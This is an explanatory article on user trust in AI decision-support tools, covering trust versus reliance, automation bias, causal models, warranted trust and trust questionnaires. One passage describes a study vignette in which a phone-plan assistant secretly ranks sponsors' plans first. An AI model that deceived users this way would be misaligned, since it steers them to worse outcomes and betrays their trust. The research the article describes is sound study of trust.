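# User trust in AI decision support: what causes it, how it is measured, and when it parts from appropriate reliance

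## What trust, reliance and reliability mean

AI decision support is software that advises a person who makes the final decision. For example, a doctor examining a chest X-ray might use an AI tool that indicates whether the patient has a collapsed lung, and then make the diagnosis. Researchers who study user trust in such systems want to know why the doctor trusts the tool and whether that trust leads to better diagnoses.

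Reliability, trust and reliance are separate things in this case. Reliability is how often the tool's outputs are correct on the cases in question. Trust is the doctor's attitude, held to some degree, that the tool will help when the outcome is uncertain and a mistake could hurt the doctor too, through a harmed patient or a lawsuit. Reliance is a behaviour, in which the doctor follows the advice or lets it shift the diagnosis.

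Trust, reliance and reliability don't determine one another. People can withhold trust from a system that is as reliable as they are. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See whose definition of trust is still used in research, describes an experiment in which participants had more confidence in their own ability than in an automatic system that performed just as well and that the experimenters had modelled on their behaviour.

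Trust can also be low while reliance is high. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave 265 physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice that human experts had produced, and told some of the physicians that it came from an AI. Radiologists rated the supposed AI advice as worse, yet wrong advice damaged their diagnoses about as much under either label. (A rating of advice quality is only a stand-in for trust, and the researchers allow that the gap in ratings may have been too small to change decisions.)

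A fairly reliable system can also go largely unused. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to judge skin lesions benign or malignant, first alone and then with advice from an AI that the researchers described as 80 percent accurate. Alone, the dermatologists were right about 63 percent of the time. In 1,384 cases the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, but the dermatologist switched to the correct answer in only 139 of them. Following the AI every time would have given correct answers for 19 of the 24 lesions (79 percent), but the dermatologists' average accuracy rose by only about one percentage point after they saw its advice.

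Some researchers define trust as an intention (a willingness to make oneself vulnerable), and others as the risky act itself. Lee and See define it as an attitude, which comes earlier in a sequence they take from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. In that sequence, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances permit. A doctor with forty patients waiting may accept a tool's answer without thinking well of the tool, but equating trust with acceptance would mean calling that doctor trusting. Since nobody can observe an attitude directly, researchers mostly use stated trust, the trust people report in questionnaires or ratings.

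Trust also differs from trustworthiness, which is the set of properties that make it reasonable to trust a system. Reliability is one of these properties, and *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2023) also lists robustness and transparency. Trust is warranted when it results from the system's trustworthiness and would change if that trustworthiness changed.

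### Appropriate reliance and its failures

A doctor given yes-or-no advice can make a mistake by following wrong advice, which is over-reliance, or by rejecting correct advice, which is under-reliance. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both mistakes as far as the available information allows.

Researchers disagree about the last clause of that definition. Suppose a tool is right on 80 of 100 patients. A doctor who follows it every time also gets 80 right. A colleague accepts the tool's answer for 80 patients picked at random and gives the opposite answer for the other 20. On average, the colleague will be right on 64 of the 80 and 4 of the 20, or 68 in all. The colleague's rate of reliance matches the tool's reliability, which researchers call calibration, but the colleague's decisions are worse than the first doctor's. The colleague lacks discrimination, the ability to tell right advice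 from wrong advice case by case.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, would not call the obedient doctor's reliance appropriate, because they regard a person who accepts everything as merely complying, however good the results. Lee and See report the contrary argument that relying on imperfect automation can be the right policy even though it leads to some wrong outcomes. Whether the doctor relied appropriately seems to depend on what the doctor could have known. If the X-rays held signs of the tool's errors, the doctor ignored them by accepting every answer. But if nothing distinguished the 20 bad answers from the 80 good ones, the doctor had no better policy available.

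The same group of people can rely on AI both too little and too much. The dermatologists in Küper's study ignored most of the advice that would have corrected them, but they also switched to a wrong answer in 82 of the 569 cases where they began with the right answer and the AI was wrong.

Automation bias and algorithm aversion are two tendencies that might explain such failures. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard contradictory information. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* traces the idea to aviation research and takes its clearest medical estimate from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced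 readers' accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person.

Deference to machines can lead people to over-rely on AI advice, and aversion to algorithms can lead them to under-rely on it, but both errors can have other causes. The physicians in Gaube's study also over-relied on advice labelled as human, so special deference to machines isn't needed to explain their errors. The dermatologists in Küper's study under-relied on advice, but no comparison group received the same advice from a colleague, so we can't tell whether they were averse to algorithms or attached to their first answers.

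### The causal diagram

A single chain of causes connects these terms:

reliability → cues → trust → reliance → decision quality

The doctor has to infer reliability from cues because it cannot be seen directly. A cue is anything observable from which a person infers trustworthiness, such as a stated accuracy figure, fluent wording, an explanation, or a run of answers that turned out well. The doctor forms some level of trust from these cues, trust inclines the doctor to follow the advice, and following it alters the diagnosis. Lee and See quote a boiler operator who used to judge the furnace by its sounds and smells and the colour of the fire, and who felt uneasy once computer control removed those cues.

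Reliability also directly affects decision quality, because following advice helps only when the advice is right. A designer who raises trust in an unreliable tool can therefore make decisions worse.

Reliance also affects later trust. In Lee and See's model, people who do not use a system see little of what it can do, so their trust has no opportunity to grow. Standard causal diagrams cannot contain loops, but they can represent this one with a separate copy of the chain for each patient, where reliance in one case influences the cues in the next. With decision support, doctors see the advice even when they reject it, but to learn whether it was right they need ground-truth feedback, which tells them the correct answer after the decision.

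Trust is only one of the causes of reliance. In Lee and See's words it "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance", and several side causes have arrows of their own:

- **Self-confidence.** Operators who trust a system little and themselves a lot tend to take manual control. In one study of a car navigation aid, system errors cut trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city.
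- **Effort.** Setting a system up can cost more work than it saves, even for someone who trusts it. Convenience can pull the other way. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students doubted AI answers but leaned on them anyway, because an AI was accessible and anonymous and spared them the social cost of asking a person.
- **Time pressure.** An operator may intend to switch an automatic controller on and have no time to do it. When the advice is already on the screen, haste more plausibly increases reliance, since checking takes time and accepting takes almost none.
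- **Accountability.** In a simulated plant, trust predicted people's willingness to delegate to a machine better than their willingness to delegate to what they thought was another operator. One explanation is that operators feel solely responsible when their partner is a machine, and share the responsibility with a human one.

### What makes an account causal

An arrow in such a diagram stands for the claim that one variable causes another. *Causal evidence in health decision making* (Kühne, Schomaker and colleagues, 2022) points out that a missing arrow matters even more, because leaving it out means assuming that no causal relation exists.

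A mediator is a variable through which a cause acts. In the chain above, trust mediates between cues and reliance. Küper and colleagues tested a similar claim with dermatologists. Those who were generally more inclined to trust technology relied more on the AI, and their trust in this particular AI statistically accounted for the link. This evidence is weakened by the fact that participants rated their trust after assessing the lesions, so their reliance may have shaped their trust.

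A confounder influences two other variables and so makes them correlate. Experience looks like one in the same data, because dermatologists with more years of practice trusted the AI slightly less and also relied on it less for reasons that trust did not account for. Trust and reliance would then correlate across doctors even if trust had no effect on reliance. Researchers who have measured experience can control for it by comparing doctors with equal experience. Controlling for a mediator such as trust would be a mistake when estimating a cue's full effect on reliance, because comparing only doctors with equal trust removes the part of the effect that works through trust.

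An intervention is a deliberate change to one variable. Kühne and colleagues use the example of an icepack on an injured knee: the causal question is how much the knee would have swollen had the same person not used it, which nobody can observe. Researchers therefore estimate an average over many people,

E(Y¹) − E(Y⁰),

where E means the expected value, Y¹ is the outcome if everyone receives the intervention and Y⁰ the outcome if no one does. For the doctor, the intervention might be a display of the tool's past errors, and Y might record whether the doctor follows a piece of wrong advice. Random assignment makes the doctors with and without the display alike on average, so that the difference between their rates of following estimates the effect. Other interventions act on the system, as in domain-informed AI, where designers build the knowledge of a field into its inputs, its structure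 or its explanations.

An account of trust is causal if it predicts what will change when someone alters one link, and theory-based if it also names the process behind that link. Lee and See's account of lingering distrust is both. Experimenters had found that operators' trust did not fully recover after a faulty controller improved. Lee and See suggest that this is because operators who have switched to manual control can no longer watch the controller work. If they are right, letting operators watch it while they keep manual control should restore more of their trust, which an experimenter could test.

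Much of the literature lists factors that correlate with trust without showing that they cause it. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) had 68 clinicians, mostly nurses, judge AI advice on fictional patients. Clinicians who intended to use AI trusted the advice more, and clinicians in general tended to trust it less on cases that seemed difficult. The researchers present these results as associations. A hospital could not infer from them that making staff keener to use AI would raise their trust in it. Benk and colleagues surveyed 1,156 empirical articles on trust in AI and concluded that the field is still mainly exploratory and lacks theoretical models fitted to particular contexts.

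### Origins in automation research

These questions predate modern AI. In the 1970s, the engineer Thomas Sheridan proposed that trust might mediate people's relationships with automation as it does their relationships with each other. Field studies and accidents made the idea more pressing. Operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied too heavily on their automated navigation system. They failed to intervene when it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In laboratory studies, researchers introduced faults into simulated plants that people were running, and found that trust dropped and then gradually rose again.

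In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley gave the field its basic vocabulary. Use is when an operator voluntarily switches automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or under-use, which they blamed largely on false alarms from systems whose designers had ignored how rare the dangerous condition was. For example, if a fault occurs once in 1,000 checks, and an alarm catches every fault but also goes off in 1 percent of healthy checks, about ten of every eleven alarms will be false. Operators who learn to ignore such an alarm are responding to its record of false alarms. The fourth term, abuse, is when designers and managers automate a task without regard for the people left to supervise it.

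Misuse and disuse roughly correspond to over-reliance and under-reliance. An operator mostly chose whether to leave a controller running, but a doctor with an AI tool decides for each patient whether to follow its advice, so being able to tell good advice from bad is far more important.

In 2004, Lee and See changed the goal from increasing trust to making it appropriate. Their first recommendation was "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." Too much trust leads to misuse and too little to disuse, so a designer who only increases trust replaces disuse with misuse. Lee and See also argued that when performance depends on people knowing when to rely on a system, a simpler, less capable one that they understand may sometimes be better than an accurate but opaque one.

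## How people judge whether an AI system deserves trust

To trust a system appropriately, people need some way to find out how good it is. The doctor using the X-ray tool has to judge how well it will do on the next image from cues such as a tidy screen, a colleague's enthusiasm and a few dozen earlier answers, some of which turned out to be wrong.

In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI*, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) compare judging an AI system's trustworthiness to judging someone's personality. People can't see extraversion directly, so they infer it from talkativeness or colourful clothes. In 1995 the psychologist Funder identified four conditions that determine how accurate such inferences are, and Schlicker and colleagues apply them to AI in their trustworthiness assessment model.

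### From the system's properties to the user's expectation

A system's properties produce cues. The user notices some of these cues, weighs them and forms an expectation about the system. That expectation can be accurate only if relevant cues are available and the user detects them and interprets them correctly.

A cue is relevant, or diagnostic, if it varies with the system's trustworthiness. For a doctor, a system's test results on patients like their own are relevant. A human-like manner can increase trust, but designers can give one to any system, whatever its capabilities.

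Users may not have access to relevant cues, such as when a vendor keeps its training data private. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2008 study of a tool for identifying targets in combat. People who did not know how reliable the tool was trusted and relied on it less than people who did.

An available cue can still go unnoticed. A vendor might publish its test results behind a faint link that a hurried doctor never clicks.

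Finally, the user can misread a cue. According to Schlicker and colleagues, lay people seem to give a few personal experiences more weight than large-scale testing, and early errors count for more than later ones. Suppose a tool was right on 900 of 1,000 test cases and is then wrong on two of a doctor's first five. Its accuracy across all the cases is about 90 percent, but a doctor who goes by the five alone will expect 60 percent. Even if the tool were exactly as accurate as it was in testing, about one doctor in twelve would see two or more errors in the first five cases.

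A doctor can also interpret every available cue properly and still misjudge an AI tool. If the tool fails on children's X-rays and nothing the doctor can see indicates this, the doctor's high opinion of it is justified but inaccurate. Training the doctor would not help, because the vendor would have to supply the missing cue.

Whether a system is trustworthy also depends on the user's standards. A novice who wants a tool that outperforms them may reasonably accept one that is right 85 percent of the time, while an expert may need 95 percent. The same system can also be more accurate for one user than for another. If a person with light skin and a person with dark skin both want a melanoma detector to be right 90 percent of the time, and it achieves 95 percent on light skin and 80 percent on dark skin, it meets the standard only for the person with light skin.

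Many cues reach the user through other people. For example, a designer tests the system and reports some of the results to a certifier, the certifier issues a label, a hospital manager reads the label, and a doctor hears the manager's praise. Each person before the doctor judges by their own standards and passes on a simplified verdict. If the designer reports only overall accuracy, the certifier cannot tell how many sick patients the tool missed. Second-hand cues save the doctor time, but the doctor then also has to judge the people who supplied them.

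### What people want to know about a system

The most widely used list of what people look for comes from research on trust between people. In 1995 the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman proposed that we judge others by their ability (whether they have the skills), their benevolence (whether they wish us well) and their integrity (whether they keep to principles we accept). These judgements, together with our general tendency to trust, make us willing to be vulnerable. Whether we then take the risk depends on what is at stake.

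Mayer and his co-authors define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, while Lee and See define it as the attitude behind that willingness. In *Trust Us*, Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen connect the two definitions by proposing that people form this willingness by weighing the attitude against the perceived risk. A driver, for example, may say that a navigation system finds the best route at rush hour and still stay on the usual road. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a similar gap in a 1994 experiment, where information about an expert system helped users judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

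Sondern and Hertel, in *Revisiting the classic ABI model of trustworthiness*, write that it is largely unclear how judgements of ability, benevolence and integrity combine. They propose that benevolence has the main effect when people's interests partly conflict, and that the strength of this effect depends on perceived ability and integrity. If they are right, adding up scores for the three would give misleading predictions of trust.

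Lee and See adapt the list to machines. They replace ability with performance (what the automation does and how well), integrity with process (how it works and whether its methods suit the situation), and benevolence with purpose (why its designers built it). A doctor using the X-ray tool might ask how often it is right, whether it responds to the lung or to an irrelevant mark on the image, and which patients the company designed it for.

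People also use the answer to one of these questions to guess the others. A doctor who sees good results may infer sound methods, and one who knows what a tool is for may infer that it does the job well. Lee and See argue that trust based on several of these answers is more stable than trust based on only one. They also report that trust between people often starts with predictable behaviour and grows into faith, while trust in automation can develop in the opposite order. In one experiment, operators who had read a description of an automatic system's purpose had faith in it from the start, and its predictability mattered only later. A new user's trust may therefore reflect the vendor's description more than the system's reliability.

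### Careful judgements and quick ones

Two doctors can see the same cues and process them differently. Lee and See distinguish three routes from information to trust:

- The analytic route is deliberate reasoning from evidence, such as estimating the chance of an error and what it would cost.
- The analogical route uses categories, rules and reputation. People trust engineers they have never met because they know how engineers train and who regulates them. Gossip works this way too. In one experiment false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but a rumour that false alarms were rarer than they really were counteracted the effect.
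- The affective route is emotional. Users feel uneasy when a system violates their expectations, often before they can say why.

Lee and See regard the affective route as the most powerful, because feelings also influence which information people look for and how they interpret it. But much of their evidence comes from outside automation, such as a gambling experiment in which healthy participants showed a stress response in their skin and began to avoid risky choices before they consciously recognised the risk.

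*Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) presents a model called MATCH, which draws on research into how people judge websites. In MATCH, a system's features display cues about the AI model's attributes, and a cue can trigger a heuristic, or rule of thumb. For example, a certificate can trigger the rule that authorities are usually right. Some people also believe that machines are generally more reliable than humans, and others take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence.

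Instead of relying on a heuristic, a user can examine the content itself, which is called systematic processing. MATCH predicts that people will fall back on heuristics when they lack the ability or motivation to do this. Such people would include AI novices and those working under heavy mental load. In a survey of how 2,500 people judged websites, they mentioned the "design look" more often than any other cue.

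Heuristics are sometimes reasonable, since no one has time to examine everything. Liao and Sundar therefore argue that designers should offer cues that are truthful, relevant to the model's real attributes and likely to lead their intended users to an accurate judgement. They also favour cues that take substantial effort to make, borrowing from the biological theory that animals' signals stay honest when weaker animals cannot produce them. For example, building a record of good independent audits takes more time and effort than displaying an accuracy figure. Liao and Sundar acknowledge that small companies may be unable to afford the most convincing cues.

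### Differences between users

Some of the variation in trust is unrelated to the system. Hoff and Bashir (2015) divided trust in automation into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust machines. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as the task, the workload and the user's mood. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the system, first by reputation and then through use. Pak and colleagues (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, consider this framework the most detailed account of how the area of use might affect trust. Under this framework, the same doctor could trust similar software differently in a clinic and in a car.

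*Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025), a theoretical paper from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, treats trust as the outcome of information processing. Like Schlicker's model, it separates the objective cues a machine provides from the user's subjective perceptions of them. It adds three ways differences between users can matter: a general belief can stand in for missing information, and personal traits can change how someone processes a cue or directly affect their behaviour.

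One such belief is the "perfect automation schema", which pairs high expectations of machines with the view that a machine should be abandoned once it makes an error. Someone who holds it might trust a new tool completely, then give up on it after one wrong answer. The paper also proposes that general beliefs shape first impressions and lose influence as information about the particular system becomes more prominent. If so, a ten-minute experiment may mostly measure what participants already thought about AI.

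Trusting people can be better than others at noticing when automation fails. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4 percent of its failures when its reliability was constant, compared with 18.7 percent for the others. One explanation they offer is that trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do.

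### Warranted trust and how to test for it

Under all these accounts, a person can reach the right level of trust for a bad reason. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, gives a causal definition that excludes such cases.

Trust in an AI system can be defined in terms of a contract, which is what the user trusts the system to do, such as give correct answers, protect privacy or treat racial groups equally. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. A person trusts the system with respect to that contract if they perceive it as trustworthy and accept being vulnerable to its actions. Trust therefore requires that the person sees some risk.

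On this definition, a person's trust is warranted if someone could, in theory, change that trust by changing the system's ability to keep the contract. Otherwise it is unwarranted. Distrust is warranted if the system's inability to keep the contract causes it.

The definition suggests a test with three steps:

1. Measure how much the user trusts the system.
2. Change its real trustworthiness, for instance by damaging the model, improving its predictions or replacing it with one that is always right.
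3. Measure trust again.

The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

Suppose a company with a large budget hires good engineers, who build an X-ray tool that is right 90 percent of the time, and good designers, who give it a polished interface. One doctor admires the interface and concludes that the tool must be right about 90 percent of the time. A second doctor reaches the same figure by comparing the tool's answers with confirmed diagnoses for 200 patients. Both are correct. The company then secretly swaps in a model that is right only 60 percent of the time and leaves the interface alone. The first doctor still expects 90 percent. The second repeats the comparison and now expects about 60 percent. The first doctor's trust was therefore unwarranted all along, even while it was high and accurate, because the interface caused it:

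budget → interface → first doctor's trust

budget → model's reliability → observed results → second doctor's trust

Budget confounds the relationship between interface quality and model quality, since it improves both. Jacovi and Miller mention a study in which an interface increased doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly increasing their accuracy.

Polish could have been a good cue for the first doctor if it was correlated with reliability. Suppose that 50 of the 100 tools on the market are polished and 40 of those are reliable, while only 10 of the 50 plain ones are. A doctor who trusts polished tools will be right about a polished tool 80 percent of the time. Schlicker and colleagues define relevance by correlation, so they would count polish as relevant in this market. Liao and Sundar would still call it irrelevant, because it does not reflect any attribute of the model.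 Their causal view has the advantage when conditions change. If cheap design software lets all 100 vendors make their tools look polished, only 50 of the polished tools will be reliable, and the doctor's rule will do no better than chance.

The test can miss warranted trust if the second measurement comes too soon, since the second doctor needs time to see new results. It can also classify unwarranted trust as warranted. If the weaker model responds more slowly and the first doctor dislikes the delay, trust will fall after the swap for a reason unrelated to accuracy. An experimenter would have to hold every cue except accuracy constant. Jacovi and Miller themselves say that methods for checking whether trust is warranted are underdeveloped.

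Warranted trust can come from two sources. Extrinsic trust comes from the system's behaviour, such as its track record or its results on suitable test cases. Intrinsic trust comes from seeing that the system's actual reasoning matches the user's idea of good reasoning. A layperson who doesn't know how to diagnose a collapsed lung therefore cannot gain intrinsic trust in an X-ray tool, however simple its workings.

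Knowing when a system is likely to be right can matter more than knowing how often it is right. Jacovi and Miller imagine a model that is no more accurate than a coin toss but whose errors follow a pattern. For example, a yes-or-no tool might be right for 45 of 50 younger patients and 5 of 50 older ones, or 50 percent overall. A doctor who knows this pattern, and not just the overall accuracy, can follow the tool for younger patients, do the opposite for older ones, and be right for 90 of the 100.

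Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that judging whether trust matches trustworthiness also requires an agreed standard of correctness. They describe a hiker caught in an approaching storm who asks an AI tool which path to take. It correctly recommends the shorter one, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on wet ground and is injured. Perhaps the hiker should have asked whether to wait instead. The test works for the X-ray tool because doctors can usually establish whether a lung had collapsed. It would work less well for a system that advises on whether a frail patient should have surgery, where people may disagree about the goal.

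### When the wording improves and the reliability does not

Suppose the company rewrites its tool's reports to read like a senior radiologist's but leaves the diagnoses unchanged. Every account above allows trust to rise as a result, but they imply different mechanisms and limits.

| Account | Implied effect on trust | What should limit the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mayer, Davis and Schoorman | Rises if readers take good wording as a sign of ability | Other evidence about ability |
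| Lee and See | Can rise at once, through feeling and resemblance to an expert | Errors that the user notices |
| Hoff and Bashir | Rises most among new users | Experience with the system |
| Liao and Sundar | Rises most among novices and people with little time | Ability and motivation to check the content |
| Schlicker and colleagues | Perceived trustworthiness rises and actual trustworthiness stays the same, unless clear wording is one of the user's own standards | Giving the wording little weight |
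| *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* | Varies with the user's traits and beliefs about machines | Salient information about this system |

An experimenter could test some of these implications by giving doctors the same diagnoses in plain or polished wording and varying how much time they have. If Liao and Sundar are right, polished wording should raise trust more among the hurried doctors. Telling some doctors the correct diagnosis after each case would show whether the effect fades with experience.

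By Jacovi and Miller's definition, any rise in trust that the wording causes is unwarranted, though they do not predict how large the rise will be. The rise could still make a user's expectation more accurate. If a tool is right 90 percent of the time, better wording might raise a doctor's estimate of its accuracy from 70 to 85 percent. But if the tool's wrong answers are as well written as its right ones, better wording cannot help the doctor tell them apart.

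### Can anyone trust a machine?

Some philosophers would reject the question of how much to trust an AI system, because they think people can only rely on machines, not trust them. In 1986 Annette Baier distinguished trusting someone from relying on an object, such as a stool to hold one's weight. (Reliance here is an attitude, not the behaviour of following advice.) If the stool breaks, its owner may be hurt but has no reason to feel betrayed, because a stool has no intentions. If we can only trust something that could betray us, and AI systems have no intentions either, then nobody can properly trust them.

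The objection has some practical importance. *Keep Trusting* points out that the European Union's proposed AI Act drew on ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI". If the objection is right, that term is misapplied, because software cannot be trustworthy.

Jacovi and Miller reply that people do attribute intentions to AI systems, so "trust" describes their attitude better than "reliance". They limit their definition to systems that users see in this way. This shows that users can trust AI systems, but not that such trust makes sense. Someone who felt betrayed by a stool would really feel that way but would still be mistaken. Jacovi and Miller can accept this, since they agree that AI has no real intent, and their definition of warranted trust requires only that the system's capability cause the trust.

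Another reply is that a machine reflects the intentions of its makers. Lee and See take this view, which is why they replace benevolence with purpose as a basis for trust. If a company adjusts its X-ray tool to flag more shadows so that hospitals order more scans, doctors have good reason to feel betrayed by the company rather than by the tool. Jacovi and Miller therefore treat trust in a developer as trust between people, which their definition of warranted trust does not cover.

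This argument matters little for explaining behaviour, because Lee and See's definition of trust requires only an attitude, which doctors can have towards software whatever philosophers call it. It matters more when researchers ask users whether an AI system is benevolent. Some users may answer as though the software had motives, while others may be thinking of the company that sells it.

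## Measuring stated trust

*To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89 percent of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires.

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most common questionnaire in 2000. They grouped words that people link to trust in machines and wrote twelve statements based on the groups. Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five statements express distrust, for example that the system is deceptive or that its actions will cause harm. The other seven express trust, for example that the system is dependable or that the respondent is confident in it.

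To get a single score, researchers reverse the distrust ratings by subtracting each from 8 and then average all twelve ratings. Suppose a doctor rates the X-ray tool 2, 1, 3, 4 and 2 on the distrust statements and 5, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6 on the trust statements. The reversed distrust ratings add up to 28 and the trust ratings to 34, so the score is 62 / 12, or about 5.2. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* notes that researchers can also average the two groups separately, which would give this doctor 4.9 for trust and 2.4 for distrust.

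### What newer questionnaires count as trust

Newer questionnaires differ in what they count as trust. In *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026) compare several from 2025 and 2026. One covers competence, benevolence and integrity, while another includes suspending critical judgement. Someone who thinks a chatbot is excellent but checks all its answers could score high on the first and low on the second.

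Lai and colleagues tested their ten-item scale on 934 people in China. It covers the AI's capability, its responsiveness to the user, and its transparency, such as whether it gives traceable sources. Other researchers treat transparency as a property of the system that may lead to trust. In an experiment that adds source links to a chatbot, scores on a scale that includes transparency can rise because users notice the links, even if they don't expect the chatbot to be more helpful.

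Respondents may also not make the distinctions that theorists make. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) used an eleven-item scale based on Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's ability, benevolence and integrity. It rejected a statistical model that treated these as three separate judgements in favour of one that merged benevolence with integrity.

In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) argue that most scales measure perceived trustworthiness instead of trust, for example by asking whether a system is reliable. Their ten statements therefore cover what respondents expect from following a piece of health advice and how they feel about relying on it. Scores on their trust items were somewhat better than scores on the Jian scale at predicting whether people followed the advice, though the margins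 of error overlapped.

### Trust in one answer, one system or AI in general

*Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes trust in a particular decision, in a type of AI and in AI as a whole. A doctor, for example, can trust a tool in general and still doubt its answer about the next patient.

Some studies measure more than one of these. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of how people look for health information, asked participants to rate eleven statements about AI assistants in general. Participants also rated their trust in the AI and in a search engine for each task, and the researchers subtracted the search engine's rating from the AI's to get relative trust. A person who gives the AI 4 and the search engine 5 has a relative trust of −1, despite trusting the AI a good deal. Researchers may also need to measure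 trust in the parts of a system separately. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) asked for separate ratings of the AI's answers and the supporting information, and *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) asked participants to rate a human adviser, the adviser's AI assistant and the two as a team.

A person's general tendency to trust machines is a poor substitute for their rating of the system itself. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) had people read about a fictional medical diagnosis app. People's general tendency to trust machines correlated with their trust in the app at 0.53 when it had performed well, but the correlation was close to zero (−0.09) when it had performed badly.

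Researchers who want a rating after every decision need a short measure. Many write a single question of their own, such as how much the person trusts this answer. It takes seconds to answer, but one careless click or unusual reading of the word "trust" changes the whole score, and the results are hard to compare with those of studies that used a different question. As a compromise, McGrath and colleagues cut the Jian scale to three statements: that the respondent can trust the AI, that they are confident in it and that it is reliable. The score is the average of the three ratings.

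### Reliability and validity of a scale

Psychologists judge a scale by its reliability and its validity. A scale's reliability has nothing to do with how often an AI system is right. It means the consistency of the measurement, which researchers usually estimate from how well the answers to different items agree. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha, and if all items vary about equally it is

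α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between pairs of items. The five trust items in Kopka's scale have an average correlation of 0.75, so alpha is 3.75 / 4, or 0.94. The maximum is 1, and Kopka and colleagues treat values above 0.75 as acceptable. Alpha rises with the number of items because random slips tend to cancel out.

Asking the same thing several times also produces a high alpha. McGrath's three statements have an alpha of 0.97, which implies an average correlation between them above 0.9. Respondents evidently see little difference between trusting an AI, being confident in it and finding it reliable.

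A trust score is valid if it measures trust and not something else. Researchers can check this by asking experts whether the items fit the definition. Kopka and colleagues had an AI model write 60 candidate items, and an automated procedure kept the 28 that grouped together most consistently. They then dropped 18 of those because at least two of ten experts considered each one irrelevant, which shows that consistent items can still be irrelevant. Researchers also check that scores correlate with related measures and not with unrelated ones, such as how physically demanding the task felt.

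Scores should also differ between systems that deserve different amounts of trust. McGrath and colleagues had people read about an assistant that recommends phone plans to a customer. In one version it ranked the plans by quality, and in the other it put sponsors' plans first without saying so. On the three-statement scale, the honest assistant averaged 5.30 and the dishonest one 2.92, although none of the statements is about honesty. But the customer in the dishonest version also ended up with a needlessly expensive plan, so people may have been reacting to the bad advice as much as to the hidden sponsorship.

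### Testing the Jian scale on AI

Scharowski and colleagues tested the Jian scale and an eight-item scale that Hoffman and colleagues proposed for AI in 2023. Each of the 1,485 participants, all U.S. residents, watched one video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. The AI performed well in one video and failed in the other. The failing chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the failing car appeared not to slow down for a pedestrian. Participants completed both scales after each video.

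The Jian scale clearly separated good performance from bad. Average ratings on its trust items were 4.57 when the chatbot answered correctly and 2.00 when it did not, and the car's averages were 4.10 and 2.06. But these failures were so blatant that almost any question would have detected them. The result doesn't show that the scale can distinguish a tool that is right 90 percent of the time from one that is right 80 percent. The participants were also only watching, so the AI's mistakes could not hurt them. Lee and See's definition of trust requires vulnerability, so under that definition the participants had little occasion to trust the AI.

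The researchers then tested whether the twelve Jian items measure a single attitude. If they do, one underlying variable should explain the correlations among all the answers. This model fit badly, scoring 0.157 on a standard index of misfit where researchers look for values below 0.06. A model with separate variables for trust and distrust, and without two problematic items, fit better but still not well, scoring 0.110. One of the two items, being wary of the AI, was equally related to trust and distrust. The other, being familiar with the AI, had little to do with either.

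A model with a single attitude fit responses to Hoffman's scale fairly well (fit statistic 0.073). However, seven of the scale's eight items are positive, so the analysis was very unlikely to reveal a separate distrust variable.

Scharowski and colleagues advise researchers to report trust and distrust as two scores and never combine them. An early version of their paper also recommended dropping the two troublesome items, but the published version, *To Trust or Distrust AI* (2025), keeps all twelve.

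### Is distrust the opposite of trust?

Jian and her co-authors treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single dimension because their participants' ratings of the two had correlations of about −0.95. The correlation in Scharowski's data was weaker, at −0.70.

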